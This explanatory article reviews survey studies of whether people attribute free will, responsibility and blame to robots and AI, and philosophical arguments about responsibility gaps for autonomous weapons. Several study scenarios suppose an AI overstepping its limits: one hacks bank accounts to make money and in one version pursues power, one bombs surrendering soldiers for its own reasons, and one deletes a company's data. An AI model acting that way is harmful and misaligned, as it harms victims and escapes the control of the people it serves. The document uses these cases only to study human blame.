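# Eddy Nahmias's robot studies and the debate over blaming AI

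## What Nahmias's robot studies found

Eddy Nahmias's robot studies are two survey experiments on whether people think humanlike robots would have free will and be morally responsible for what they do. Nahmias ran them with Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall, and they published the results as "When Do Robots Have Free Will?", a chapter in *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience* (Feltz, Missal and Sims, 2020). The studies are part of a wider debate about blaming machines. Psychologists such as Bertram Malle ask when people blame a robot for a particular choice, while philosophers and lawyers ask who should answer for the harm a machine does and whether anyone could wrong a machine.

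Nahmias, a philosopher at Georgia State University, works in experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study how non-philosophers think about topics such as free will. He thinks free will comes in degrees, and in *E4 Eddy Nahmias*, an interview by Uniandes, a university in Bogotá, he cites criminal punishment as a case where the degree matters in practice.

In this literature, free will usually means the control over one's choices and actions that an agent needs in order to deserve praise or blame. Moral responsibility means being the kind of agent that can deserve praise, blame, reward or punishment for its actions. Blame is a negative moral judgment of an agent for one particular act or omission, so someone can think a robot is responsible in general without blaming it for anything. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as pain, fear or the look of a colour.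 Philosophers distinguish it from access consciousness, which means having information available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is at least conceivable that a machine could have access consciousness while feeling nothing.

The studies measure attributions, which are people's judgments, possibly mistaken, that something has a capacity or status. The robots are fictional, and participants know only what they read in a few paragraphs of text. Their answers show how people apply terms like "free" and "deserves punishment", but cannot show that any machine is free or deserves punishment.

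Philosophers still have reason to care about the answers, because many defend their theories of free will by appealing to intuitions they believe are widely shared. Nahmias and colleagues hold that a theory should either fit the ordinary understanding of free will or come with an explanation of why ordinary people are mistaken.

### Shepherd's wallet experiment

The design came from the philosopher Joshua Shepherd. In *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* (2014; print version 2015), he noted that the leading theorists of free will said little about consciousness. Some of them tie free action to an agent's settled values, others to the ability to recognise and respond to reasons. A machine that behaved exactly like a human being would arguably respond to reasons as well as a human does. If people still denied that it had free will because it was not conscious, their idea of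 free will would have to involve more than the ability to respond to reasons.

Shepherd tested this with a vignette study, in which people read short scenarios that differ in one or more details and then answer questions about them. He recruited 179 adults on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They all read about future humanoid machines that could be distinguished from people only with something like an X-ray. Some read that the machines actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate about what to do. The rest read that the machines do none of this, even when they say "Ouch!". One of the machines, Sal, then sees that a man has left his wallet on a café table. Depending on the version, Sal either returns the wallet or steals it.

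On a six-point scale, agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 for the conscious machine and 2.97 for the non-conscious one. (The paper's description of the procedure mislabels 1 as strong agreement, but Shepherd reads high numbers as agreement.) The effect was large by the usual standards, with a partial eta squared of .34, which measures how much of the variation in answers goes with the description once the other factors in the design are set aside. Whether Sal stole the wallet or returned it made no difference. Answers about responsibility, control, blame or praise, and whether Sal had decided to do what he did closely followed the answers about free will, though Shepherd does not report those figures. Most participants could also make sense of a non-conscious machine that behaves just like a person, with 68 of the 94 who answered agreeing that they could.

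### The two studies

Nahmias and colleagues wanted to know which part of consciousness accounted for people's judgments. The scenario in their first study, with 324 Georgia State undergraduates after exclusions, did not mention consciousness. Some students read about robots with computers for brains and bodies of metal and plastic that look, talk and act just like humans. In one version the robots learn from experience, and in another programmers had equipped them in advance with all the information they would need. A control group read about human beings. Every version ended with the same everyday scenes. Taylor yells and guards a hand after a car door slams on it, Sam apologises profusely for knocking over a glass of water, Kelly frees a dog's trapped paw, Frances shivers in the snow and puts on gloves, and Ryan hesitates between two breakfast cereals.

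The students then rated their agreement with statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and the researchers combined the ratings into seven scales. The free-will scale covered making choices, being able to do otherwise, controlling one's actions and having those actions be up to oneself. The responsibility scale covered deserving blame, punishment and reward. Separate scales covered basic emotions, such as fear and sadness, and Strawsonian emotions, such as guilt, regret, pride and indignation, through which people hold themselves and one another to account. The latter are named after the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who grounded responsibility in such attitudes.

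Students rated the robots below the humans on every scale, although their behaviour was identical. The robots' average ratings were near the middle of the scale, which suggests that people were unsure what to say about them. Whether the robots were described as learning or preprogrammed had no detectable effect on any of the results. Nahmias and colleagues had not expected this. They suggest that the detail may have mattered little to readers, or that people may believe so firmly that robots are preprogrammed that a few sentences cannot change their minds.

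Study 2 kept the opening and the paragraphs on learning but replaced the everyday scenes with a statement about the robots' minds. In one version, the robots have components that enable conscious experiences, and they actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions. In the other, they process information and behave in the same ways but only appear to have these experiences. The final sample was 278 of 474 students. Some of the students not included had read a third version, in which consciousness has no influence on behaviour. Responses to it did not differ significantly from responses to the conscious version, probably because the idea is hard to get across, so the researchers left it out of the analysis.

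| Scale | Study 1: humans above robots (t) | Study 2: conscious v. non-conscious robots (F) |
|---|---|---|
| Free will | 12.62 | 3.89 (p = .05) |
| Moral responsibility | 10.72 | 0.80 (not significant) |
| Basic emotions | 20.00 | 13.73 (p < .001) |
| Strawsonian emotions | 17.21 | 6.89 (p < .01) |
| Conscious sensation | 14.73 | 22.03 (p < .001) |
| Reason and reflection | 14.94 | 0.55 (not significant) |
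| Understanding of minds | 10.28 | 2.36 (not significant) |

Both t and F compare the difference between groups with the spread of answers within them. An F of this kind is the square of a t, so the free-will result in Study 2 corresponds to a t of about 2, compared with more than 12 in Study 1. Whether an agent was a robot affected the answers far more than whether a robot was conscious. In Study 2, students who read that the robots were conscious rated them higher on free will and emotion, but not significantly higher on responsibility.

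### What carried the free-will effect

The researchers used mediation analysis to find out why describing the robots as conscious raised free-will ratings. Some of the effect may pass through emotion ratings, for example, if the description raises them and if, among people who read the same description, those who give higher emotion ratings also give higher free-will ratings. The analysis estimates each of these links separately, then checks how much of the description's effect on free-will ratings remains when emotion ratings are held constant.

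Reading that the robots were conscious raised free-will ratings by .31 of a point, ratings for Strawsonian emotions by .40, for basic emotions by .59 and for sensations by .91. With the description and the other ratings held constant, an extra point for Strawsonian emotions was associated with a free-will rating .37 of a point higher, an extra point for basic emotions with one .19 higher, and an extra point for sensations with a negligible .04. Multiplying the two figures for each kind of rating gives about .15 through Strawsonian emotions, .11 through basic emotions and .04 through sensations, which add up to nearly all of the .31. The description's remaining effect was .0034. Attributed emotions therefore accounted for most of the free-will effect and attributed sensations for little of it, even though the description had raised the sensation ratings most.

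This is what Nahmias and colleagues hoped to see, because they think a free agent must be able to care about what it does. However, they manipulated what each student read about consciousness but only measured the emotion ratings. A student who likes robots might rate them higher on both guilt and free will without either judgment causing the other. Another might first decide that the robots are free and then credit them with pride and regret. The estimate of the remaining direct effect is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −.26 to .26, so the direct effect could still be most of the size of the original effect.

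### Responsible but not free?

Nahmias drew a bolder conclusion about responsibility in *When Would a Robot Have Free Will?* (2019), a post for the Neuroethics Blog. It came out on 1 April and began with an invented news item about a Japanese care robot that bore responsibility for agreeing to a patient's request for a lethal dose of drugs, as Conscious Entities' *Feeling free* (2019) recounts. His serious suggestion was that ordinary people separate the capacity for free will from the capacities an agent needs to be responsible. They may be willing to hold an intelligent but non-conscious robot responsible while doubting that it has free will. If so, philosophers who define free will as the control that responsibility requires have made up a technical term, perhaps a useful one, rather than described the everyday idea.

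The post also drew on scenarios in which robots or aliens either had or lacked conscious sensations, conscious emotions, and language and intelligence. People's attributions of free will tracked their attributions of conscious emotion more closely than those of the other capacities. They attributed more free will to aliens than to robots, and put dolphins and dogs near the level of human adults. Hardly anyone blames a dog as they would blame an adult, so if people do think dogs are nearly as free as adults, this suggests that they also attribute free will without a matching degree of responsibility.

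Study 2 gives the suggestion about robots less support than its table appears to, because a non-significant difference does not show that two groups answered alike. If the groups were about equal in size, the reported F values correspond to differences of roughly .24 standard deviations for free will and .11 for responsibility. If the responsibility difference ran in the same direction, its 95% interval is about −.13 to .34, which includes an effect as large as the one on free will. The researchers would have had to compare the two effects directly to show that consciousness matters more for free will than for responsibility, and the chapter has no such test.

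The free-will effect is fragile too. It is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, and although the researchers had predicted it, it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven scales. Its partial eta squared works out at about .014, compared with Shepherd's .34. The responsibility scale was less sensitive than the free-will scale. It had five items rather than eight, and its items were less consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, was .73 against .84), which makes a real difference harder to detect. One of the five items was about blaming the robots relative to their programmers, and a student might well answer it the same way whether or not the robots feel anything.

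Study 1 contains evidence on the other side. The researchers asked the students who read about robots whether the robots had conscious experiences. Those who said yes attributed more free will to the robots (t = 5.97) and clearly more responsibility (t = 4.72) than those who said no. Because the students sorted themselves into these groups, the comparison cannot show that belief in the robots' consciousness caused the higher ratings. The students who said yes also rated the robots higher on every other scale. Nahmias and colleagues call their results on responsibility inconsistent. Both samples consisted of students at a single university with an average age of about 20, and more than two thirds of them were women.

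Shepherd's results conflict with this, because he found that consciousness raised blame and responsibility along with free will. Nobody has shown why the studies differ, but their wording may explain it. Shepherd's participants judged a specific act by a named machine, while the students in Study 2 judged robots in general, with no particular act to consider. Shepherd also told his participants that the non-conscious machines do not consciously deliberate. Some of them may have concluded that Sal did not deliberate at all, and agreement that Sal had decided to take the wallet fell along with the other ratings. In Study 2, the description did not mention deliberation and had no detectable effect on how well students thought the robots could reason. So perhaps people withhold responsibility from a machine when they doubt that it makes decisions, and care less about whether it feels. An experiment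 that varied the act and the line about deliberation separately could test this.

Another experiment in Shepherd's paper gives Nahmias some support. Participants read about Jim, who has no conscious control over his left hand, which punches someone in a bar. When the story described Jim as a violent man who enjoys fights, participants on average denied that he acted of his own free will (2.91 out of 6) but leaned towards calling him responsible (4.03) and worthy of blame (4.23). People can evidently deny that someone acted freely and still hold him responsible. Shepherd suspects that participants did so because Jim's character made them want to blame him. If so, their answers would reflect a bias more than their concepts of freedom and responsibility.

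### What people mean by "conscious"

All of this assumes that participants understood "conscious" as the researchers did. In *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* (2021), Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater doubt this, arguing that in ordinary use the word mostly concerns being awake, being aware and exercising control. Dictionary entries partly support them, with senses such as "aware of what one is doing" and "deliberate; intentional". If participants read the word that way, telling them that a robot is not conscious comes close to telling them that it does not know or control what it is doing. They would then naturally rate it as less free, whether or not they thought about felt experience.

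Sytsma and Snater asked 886 people from more than 100 countries, recruited through advertisements for a free personality test, to imagine a duplicate of themselves. For 482 of them, the duplicate was an android with a computer simulation of their brain. For the other 404, it was a molecule-by-molecule physical copy. Participants rated 25 statements about the duplicate from 1 to 7, and the study's *Supplemental Materials* give the averages. The android scored 4.35 for free will and the physical copy 4.62, which was not a significant difference. After correction for multiple tests, the ratings differed significantly on only three items: feeling pain, being alive and deserving human rights. The android averaged 4.88 for responsibility for its actions, about half a point above its score for free will. That agrees with Nahmias's suggestion, although "responsible for her actions" is a looser phrase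 than deserving blame or punishment.

Sytsma and Snater then used cluster analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike. The analyses repeatedly grouped free will with being conscious, being self-conscious and being aware of oneself, and did not place it especially close to having emotions. They put feeling pain and seeing colours, which philosophers treat as standard examples of the same thing, in different top-level groups. One of the four main analyses placed the free-will group next to emotions, moods and being alive, which is nearer to what Nahmias would predict. Only 41% of the participants who reached a demanding check on whether they had read the instructions passed it, but analysing only those who passed gave similar results.

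Nahmias's emotion result partly answers this objection. The scenarios in Study 2 explained "conscious" as feeling pain, seeing colours and experiencing emotions. If students had taken "non-conscious" to mean unaware or out of control, they should have rated the non-conscious robots lower on reasoning and on awareness of their own thoughts, but those ratings were not significantly lower. The free-will scale also included items about control. If the description had worked by telling readers whether the robots were in control, some of its effect on that scale should have remained after the emotion ratings were held constant. The estimate of the remaining effect was close to zero, though imprecise. This answer is weaker for Shepherd's experiment, where the description included conscious deliberation. It also does not support the broader idea that people tie free will to felt experience as such,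 because the sensations students attributed to the robots had almost no effect on free-will ratings in Study 2. That finding is consistent with Sytsma and Snater's view.

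## What makes people blame a robot

The students in Study 2 judged robots in general, but people usually blame someone for something specific. Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, studies what people want to know before they blame someone.

### The steps to blame

Malle (2021), in *Moral Judgments*, describes blame as the result of an orderly search for information. It begins when someone notices that an event breaks a norm, a shared standard for what people may or must do. The person judging then asks whether an agent caused the event and, if so, whether the agent acted intentionally. If the act was intentional, the person considers the agent's reasons, which lower blame when they justify the act and raise it when they do not. If the act was unintentional, the person asks whether the agent could have prevented the outcome and whether it had a duty to.

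Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian. If it swerved on purpose to miss a child, that reason counts in its favour. If it hit the pedestrian by accident, people will want to know whether it could have foreseen the collision, was physically able to stop, and had the job of looking out for pedestrians. Malle distinguishes blame from the simpler judgment that an intentional act is morally wrong. Blame applies to the agent, also covers accidents, and comes in degrees. Even so, people can judge blame in about 1.6 seconds.

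In Mark Alicke's rival model, people react to the event first and then interpret the facts to suit their reaction. Malle considers the evidence for this indirect, though he grants that people have a lot of leeway in judging what someone could have known or done.

None of Malle's steps involves judging whether the agent feels anything. The judge has to think that the agent has goals and beliefs and could have acted otherwise, and a machine might meet those conditions without feeling any emotion. This may explain why ratings of responsibility in Study 2 did not clearly depend on whether the robot was conscious. The students rated the conscious and non-conscious robots about equally on reasoning. If blame depends on reasoning and control, learning that a robot feels pain should make little difference to how much people blame it.

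The explanation fits only loosely, because the students had no particular act to judge by these steps. Study 2 could also easily have missed a real difference in responsibility, in which case there would be nothing to explain. And if people also base attributions of free will on the capacity to choose, it is harder to explain why consciousness raised the free-will ratings.

### Choice without a soul

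Malle had already found evidence that choice matters for both. With Andrew Monroe and Kyle Dillon, he ran two experiments in 2014 on whether people base judgments of free will and blame on an agent's capacity to choose or on its having a soul. As Brown University (2014) reported, the first experiment assigned each of 197 online participants one of five agents:

- a normal human being
- an "akratic" human, whose thoughts cannot control his actions
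- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

Participants read about seven transgressions, rated how much blame the agent deserved for each, and then said whether it had abilities such as choosing and forming intentions, and whether it had a soul. They generally thought that the normal human and the akratic human both had souls, but that only the normal one had free will. They thought the cyborg had free will but mostly thought it had no soul. The normal human and the cyborg received the most blame, and the akratic human and the robot received the least.

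The second experiment, with 124 new participants, used agents that had a soul, the capacity for choice, both or neither. In both experiments, psychological capacities such as choice and intention best predicted judgments of free will and blame. Monroe reports in In-Mind's *Free will without metaphysics* that judgments about choice accounted for 41% of the variation in free-will judgments and 52% of the variation in blame. Judgments about souls accounted for 7% of the variation in free-will judgments and none of the variation in blame, although 68% of the participants in the second experiment said they believed in souls.

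Malle and his colleagues concluded that people might come to see a robot as free if they thought it could make independent, intentional choices. The experiments support this less directly than they support the point about souls. The agent that could choose but had no soul was a cyborg with a human brain, which readers would presumably expect to feel pain and fear. The robot in the second experiment had no soul and could not choose. Answering Nahmias's question requires separating choice from feeling, but the experiments only separate choice from having a soul.

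Later work by Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) helps explain why views about free will in general may have little to do with blame. In four studies, they tested whether weakening people's belief in free will changes how they judge wrongdoers. They suggest that it has little or no effect because people judging an immoral act consider whether the wrongdoer was able to choose, rather than their general belief about free will.

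### Robots that refuse to sacrifice one person

In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) ran two online experiments with 316 people in which a robot or a human faced the same moral dilemma, based on the trolley problem. In the wording the group later used, a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rails in a coal mine and notices four miners on a train without brakes. The train will kill them unless the agent switches it to a side track, where it will kill one other miner.

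Participants expected the sacrifice of the one miner more strongly from the robot than from the human, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not making it. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, but blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

The difference in blame has held up better than the difference in expectations. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) reanalysed the first 2015 experiment and found no significant difference between the share of participants who would permit the robot to switch the train (73.5%) and the share who would permit the human to (65.4%). In later American replications, people's norms for the two were indistinguishable. But across a series of studies with more than 3,000 Americans, participants blamed the robot more than the human for doing nothing. The effect was small, averaging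 0.25 standard deviations, and blame for the two did not differ when they made the sacrifice.

If people apply the same norm to the human and the robot, the extra blame has to come from a later step. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a human would hold back, and so excuse him, but find this hard to do for a robot. Feeling could then affect blame indirectly, because most people understand the horror of causing someone's death and may blame the repairman less for that reason, without supposing that the robot feels it too. These experiments did not test whether participants would blame the two equally if they learned that the robot was also horrified.

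A robot's appearance might affect how easily people imagine its reasons. Malle and Scheutz's *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016) reported three studies that illustrated the mine story with drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical robot or a stationary AI system. In the first, with 633 participants, blame for the human averaged 47.9 out of 100 when he acted and 27.8 when he did not. Participants blamed the mechanical robot less when it acted (24.0) than when it did not (31.4). They judged the humanoid robot much as they judged the human, even though its story had the same wording as the mechanical robot's.

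This is weak evidence that looks matter. The reversal disappeared when the story emphasised the single miner who would die, and the direct comparison between the two robots was not significant (p = .11). The second study, with 941 participants, did not replicate the result. In the third, with 423, the mechanical robot again differed from the human in the expected direction, but not significantly (p = .08). For readers who saw no pictures, the paper reports p = .031 for the difference between robot and human, but that figure is one-sided, and the usual two-sided test gives about .06. Malle and Scheutz acknowledge the failed replication and attribute it partly to the effect's small size.

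The replication in Japan was more successful. The first of two experiments by Komatsu and colleagues had 503 Japanese participants after exclusions. Blame for doing nothing averaged 30.4 for the robot and 22.0 for the human, while blame for acting was about equal. The second experiment tested both Japanese and American participants and changed the act to opening a chute, which drops a load of coal and a worker onto the track. The robot again received more blame for doing nothing, 23.7 against 14.3. This difference was clearer among the Japanese participants and was not significant among the Americans alone.

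### People who will not blame a robot

These averages include many people who reject the question. Participants explained their ratings in writing, and the researchers counted those who said that a robot cannot be blamed or that the blame belongs to its programmers. In the three appearance studies, 35.5%, 32.5% and 23% of participants who judged an artificial agent said one of these things. In the experiments by Komatsu and colleagues, which also counted people who objected to being asked what the robot was permitted to do, the figures were 16.3% and 18.7% in Japan and 25.1% in the United States. Some of these people set the blame scale to zero, which lowers the average for robots and can make it look as if everyone blames robots a little less.

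Far fewer people object to holding a robot to a norm than to blaming it. In the second experiment by Komatsu and colleagues, 4.6% of participants rejected the robot as a target of judgment when they explained what it was permitted to do, compared with about 18% when they explained their blame. This matches Malle's distinction between judging an act and judging an agent.

According to Komatsu and colleagues, people in earlier studies who refused to blame robots wrote that a robot has no moral compass, lacks moral emotions or conscious thought, or only follows its program. Feeling may therefore matter from the start for some people, who will not begin Malle's sequence of questions unless they think the agent has the right kind of mind. An account of how people assign blame once they accept that a robot can be blamed could be correct and still miss this first step.

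The comparison between Japan and the United States offers little support for the idea that people blame a robot only if they think it can feel. Japanese participants credited robots with more capacity for fear, pain and joy than Americans did (3.45 against 2.17 on a ten-point scale) and were less likely to refuse to blame them, which fits that idea. But the feeling ratings did not predict the difference in refusals, which Komatsu and colleagues attribute to broader cultural beliefs about robots.

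### What the robot knew

The philosophers Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart studied robot blame through *mens rea*, the guilty state of mind that criminal law usually requires for an offence. They used the example of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk of harm. *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* describes their 2021 experiment with 347 people. In the scenario, a robot called Jarvis manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser despite being aware of a 20% chance that it will pollute the local groundwater.

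The simplest Jarvis has concepts such as potato and dollar but lacks the concepts of pollution and human health. A more advanced version has them, can converse, and forms hypotheses about what people think and feel. The most advanced version also has something like emotions, which it learns by associating "distress" with a low battery or an overheating motor, for example.

Participants were much more willing to say the second Jarvis knew of the risk than to say the first did, and they blamed the second more. Adding the emotion-like states did not significantly change either rating. The robot's sophistication had a large effect on how much knowledge participants attributed to it (partial eta squared .347) and a smaller effect on blame (.131), but no effect on whether they thought using the fertiliser was wrong. People apparently thought the simplest robot had done something wrong but was not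 to blame for it.

Kneer and Stuart conclude that understanding other minds is the threshold for blame. However, the second Jarvis gained new concepts and language along with that understanding, so any of these could have raised the ratings. The result for emotion is also hard to interpret, because a robot that labels an overheating motor "distress" doesn't necessarily feel distress, and readers may not have thought that it did.

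In the second experiment in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) asked 513 people about the robot, a human employee or a company that used the same fertiliser. This time they told participants whether the agent knew about the pollution. The agent's knowledge affected blame far more (partial eta squared .219) than the type of agent did (.038), and participants judged the act equally wrong for all three agents.

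Participants blamed the robot less than the human or the company when people fell ill. They even blamed it less in that case than when heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody was harmed. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once there are real victims, people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. The finding is surprising, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The drop in blame was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = .047) and not significant when it didn't know (p = .078).

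Participants might have meant only figuratively that the robot "knew", as when people say a thermostat "knows" that a room is cold. To check, Stuart and Kneer had them rate separate statements that Jarvis knew, that it "knew" in quotation marks, that it had the information and that it was aware. Participants did not limit their agreement to the figurative one.

### Sharing blame with a person

In most real cases, a machine acts alongside people. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied scenarios from driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. Across three studies with 628 people, participants blamed the agent that broke a norm more than the one that followed it, and this difference was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, the more participants blamed one agent, the less they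 blamed the other, whether the first was the human or the machine.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a case in which a user tells an AI system to make money and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. The 50 participants in the first study blamed the AI more than the user, with average ratings of 78.4 and 45 out of 100. Later studies varied who set the goal, who chose hacking as the method and who carried it out.

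| Scenario | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User asks for money; AI chooses hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| AI orders a human to make money by hacking | 86.5 | 57.2 |
| AI asks for money; human chooses hacking | 93.8 | 25.3 |

The first two rows fit Malle's account well. When the user asks for the crime, the user has the guilty intention, and when the AI picks the crime as a means to an innocent end, the AI has it. Also giving the AI its own goal, a wish for power, did not make people blame it more. In the first study's written explanations, 26% of responses mentioned intention or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned the breaking of a norm.

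The role reversals show that the type of agent still matters. A human who chose to hack received about 20 points more blame than an AI that made the same choice. When one agent ordered the hacking and the other obeyed, participants blamed the human more in either role. Carro and Lagnado think this is because people assume a human can refuse an order more easily than an AI. In the studies by Meier and colleagues, neither agent followed the other's orders, which may be why their participants treated humans and machines alike.

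Carro and Lagnado also added the AI's developer to the story, a company that had either ignored worrying safety tests or failed to run them. Participants then blamed the user less but blamed the AI about as much as before. All these results come from variations on one story about bank accounts, with British and American participants.

### What a blame rating measures

A participant who gives a robot 60 out of 100 for blame may be condemning it morally, or may mean only that it caused the harm. People use the word in this second sense when they blame a hurricane for deaths or a dead battery for a missed call. Malle excludes this sense from his theory, but a researcher can't tell from the rating which sense a participant meant.

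Some results count against a purely causal reading of blame. Jarvis spread the same fertiliser in every version of the story, yet people blamed it more when it could understand more. When the AI followed an order to hack, participants rated it 62.2 as a cause of the loss but 47.4 for blame. So people seem to mean more than causation by "blame", at least when asked how much of it an agent *deserves*.

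It is unclear what people mean when they say they blame a robot. Stuart and Kneer tested whether people meant "knew" literally, but they did not run the same test on "blame". They also note that philosophers disagree about what blame is. Some see it as a judgment, possibly an unemotional one, that someone has acted badly by moral standards. Others think it involves resentment or indignation, and still others treat it as a way to make a wrongdoer feel sorry. Someone could judge that a robot acted badly without resenting it or expecting remorse from it, and the rating scale would not distinguish that judgment from the other kinds of blame.

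These experiments also provide little evidence about whether a robot's capacity to feel affects blame, because most of them did not vary it. Shepherd's wallet experiment did, but changed conscious deliberation at the same time. Perhaps the most telling evidence is an incidental result from the third appearance study. Participants rated robots very low on the capacity for fear, pain and pleasure (1.61 on average), yet most of those who judged an artificial agent did not reject it as a target of blame. But they rated robots in general, and did so after reading the story, so some may have imagined that the robot in the mine could feel more than their ratings suggest.

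## Who is responsible when a machine causes harm

Surveys can show whom people blame for a harm, but not who deserves the blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow argued that nobody may deserve it when a sufficiently independent machine does something terrible. Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any human or machine responsible. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, credit the term to a 2004 article by Andreas Matthias.

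### Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons

Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The AI has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, but they do not justify it. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

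Sparrow's first premise is that a just war requires someone who can answer, morally and legally, for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies at least this much respect, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. There is also a practical reason, since nobody could prosecute war crimes without identifying the culprits. Sparrow accepts that wars include accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that *typically* leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

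The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, whoever sends it into battle takes on the responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

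The commanding officer is a more natural candidate for blame. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for any deaths that result. Sparrow thinks this is fair for a weapon that is merely hard to predict. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions but don't determine them. Punishing the officer for the machine's decisions therefore becomes less fair as the machine decides more for itself.

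Armies could insist that a human approve every attack, but Sparrow doubts they would for long. Human approval may take too long in a fast air battle, and an enemy can jam the communications link. Even a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on an AI system to tell friend from foe.

The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. On Sparrow's account, being morally responsible means being an appropriate target of praise or blame, and therefore of reward or punishment. He thinks we cannot punish a machine that cannot suffer. That leaves nobody who can fairly be held responsible, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical for the foreseeable future, because it would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

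Sparrow says that autonomy and responsibility go together, and that nobody else is responsible for what an autonomous agent does. But if a machine that cannot be responsible is therefore not fully autonomous, it is less clear why its autonomy should excuse the officer. Sparrow answers that some agents, such as child soldiers, fall in a middle region. They make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they do not understand the moral significance of their actions well enough to be responsible for them. He expects military robots to enter this region and stay there.

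### Does punishment require suffering?

Sparrow considers whether an army could punish a guilty robot by docking its wages, restricting its movements, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. These measures might satisfy people's desire for revenge, but he does not think they would be punishment unless the robot suffered and its suffering mattered to us morally. If the robot turned out to be innocent, we would have to feel that we had wronged it and owed it compensation.

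In Nahmias's second study, free-will ratings correlated with the emotions students attributed to the robots, but students did not rate robots that felt pain significantly higher on responsibility, which included deserving punishment. This result is not evidence that people share Sparrow's view.

Sparrow is making a claim about what punishment is, so a survey cannot refute it. But part of his case is that we find it hard to imagine holding a machine responsible, which is less convincing if many people find it easy. Sparrow also thinks that the ability to suffer is not enough to make someone fit for punishment. Child soldiers can suffer, but in his view they are not fit for punishment because they cannot understand how it is connected to their crime. Guilt might involve both the suffering and the understanding he requires, since it is painful and includes recognising that one has done wrong.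 It is also one of the Strawsonian emotions that Nahmias measured.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* defends the opposite view, that a robot could be blameworthy without feeling pain. The essay proposes that engineers give military robots "machine guilt", an internal state that represents an action as wrong, represents how serious the wrong was, and causes the robot to judge similar actions differently in future. Criticism from people around the robot would trigger this state. Human guilt has some of the same functions, and the essay suggests that a machine could carry them out without the unpleasant feeling.

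Whether it is reasonable to punish a robot depends on what punishment is for. A robot that cannot feel pain might qualify if the aim is to correct the offender, but not if the aim is to make wrongdoers suffer as they deserve. Even the aim of correction raises a problem, because an engineer who retrains a faulty model also corrects it, and few people would call that punishment.

### Danaher's retribution gap

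According to The Gradient's account, the philosopher John Danaher (2016) argued that people are natural retributivists, who want wrongdoers punished because they deserve it. He predicted that people would not see robots as deserving punishment. After a robot caused harm, people would then want to punish someone but have no one who deserved it, a mismatch Danaher calls a retribution gap. They might scapegoat a programmer or manufacturer who had done nothing wrong. Alternatively, enough such cases might make people doubt that retribution is a good reason to punish anyone.

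Danaher also considered ways to close the gap. The law could make commanders strictly liable, meaning they would answer for the harm whether or not they were at fault. Or people might come to see robots as so humanlike that punishing them would be satisfying.

Some evidence favours that last possibility. In a 2012 experiment by Peter Kahn and colleagues, which The Gradient also describes, a robot named Robovie judged a game and wrongly told participants that they had not found enough items to win. Experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, but 71% of participants believed it was acting on its own. 65% held it at least partly accountable, while none would have held a vending machine accountable. People may hold a robot accountable without wanting to punish it. Gabriel Lima and colleagues asked about punishment directly in 2021 and found that people did want to punish automated agents,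 although they did not expect the punishment to deter wrongdoing or achieve retribution.

Punishing robots would close Danaher's gap if people were content with it, but it would not close Sparrow's. Victims might feel that justice had been done even though nobody who deserved punishment had received any. People's willingness to blame robots therefore does not solve Sparrow's problem, and it could make a responsibility gap harder to notice.

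### Where the machine's share of blame goes

An AI system is not a legal person and cannot pay compensation, so a court cannot leave the blame with it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines where people put the blame instead. In the study, 199 Americans acted as mock jurors, and each judged two of four stories about accidental harm involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of a company's data. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

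Of the 190 participants whose answers passed the attention checks in both stories, 36% assigned some fault to the AI at least once. They did so in 39.6% of answers about the manuscript and 37.1% of those about the deleted data, but in only 15.6% of those about the kidnapping and 9.5% of those about the weight-loss plan. The researchers had made the deployer one of the causes of the harm only in the manuscript and deleted-data stories, so some of the blame for the AI may have been blame for the company behind it.

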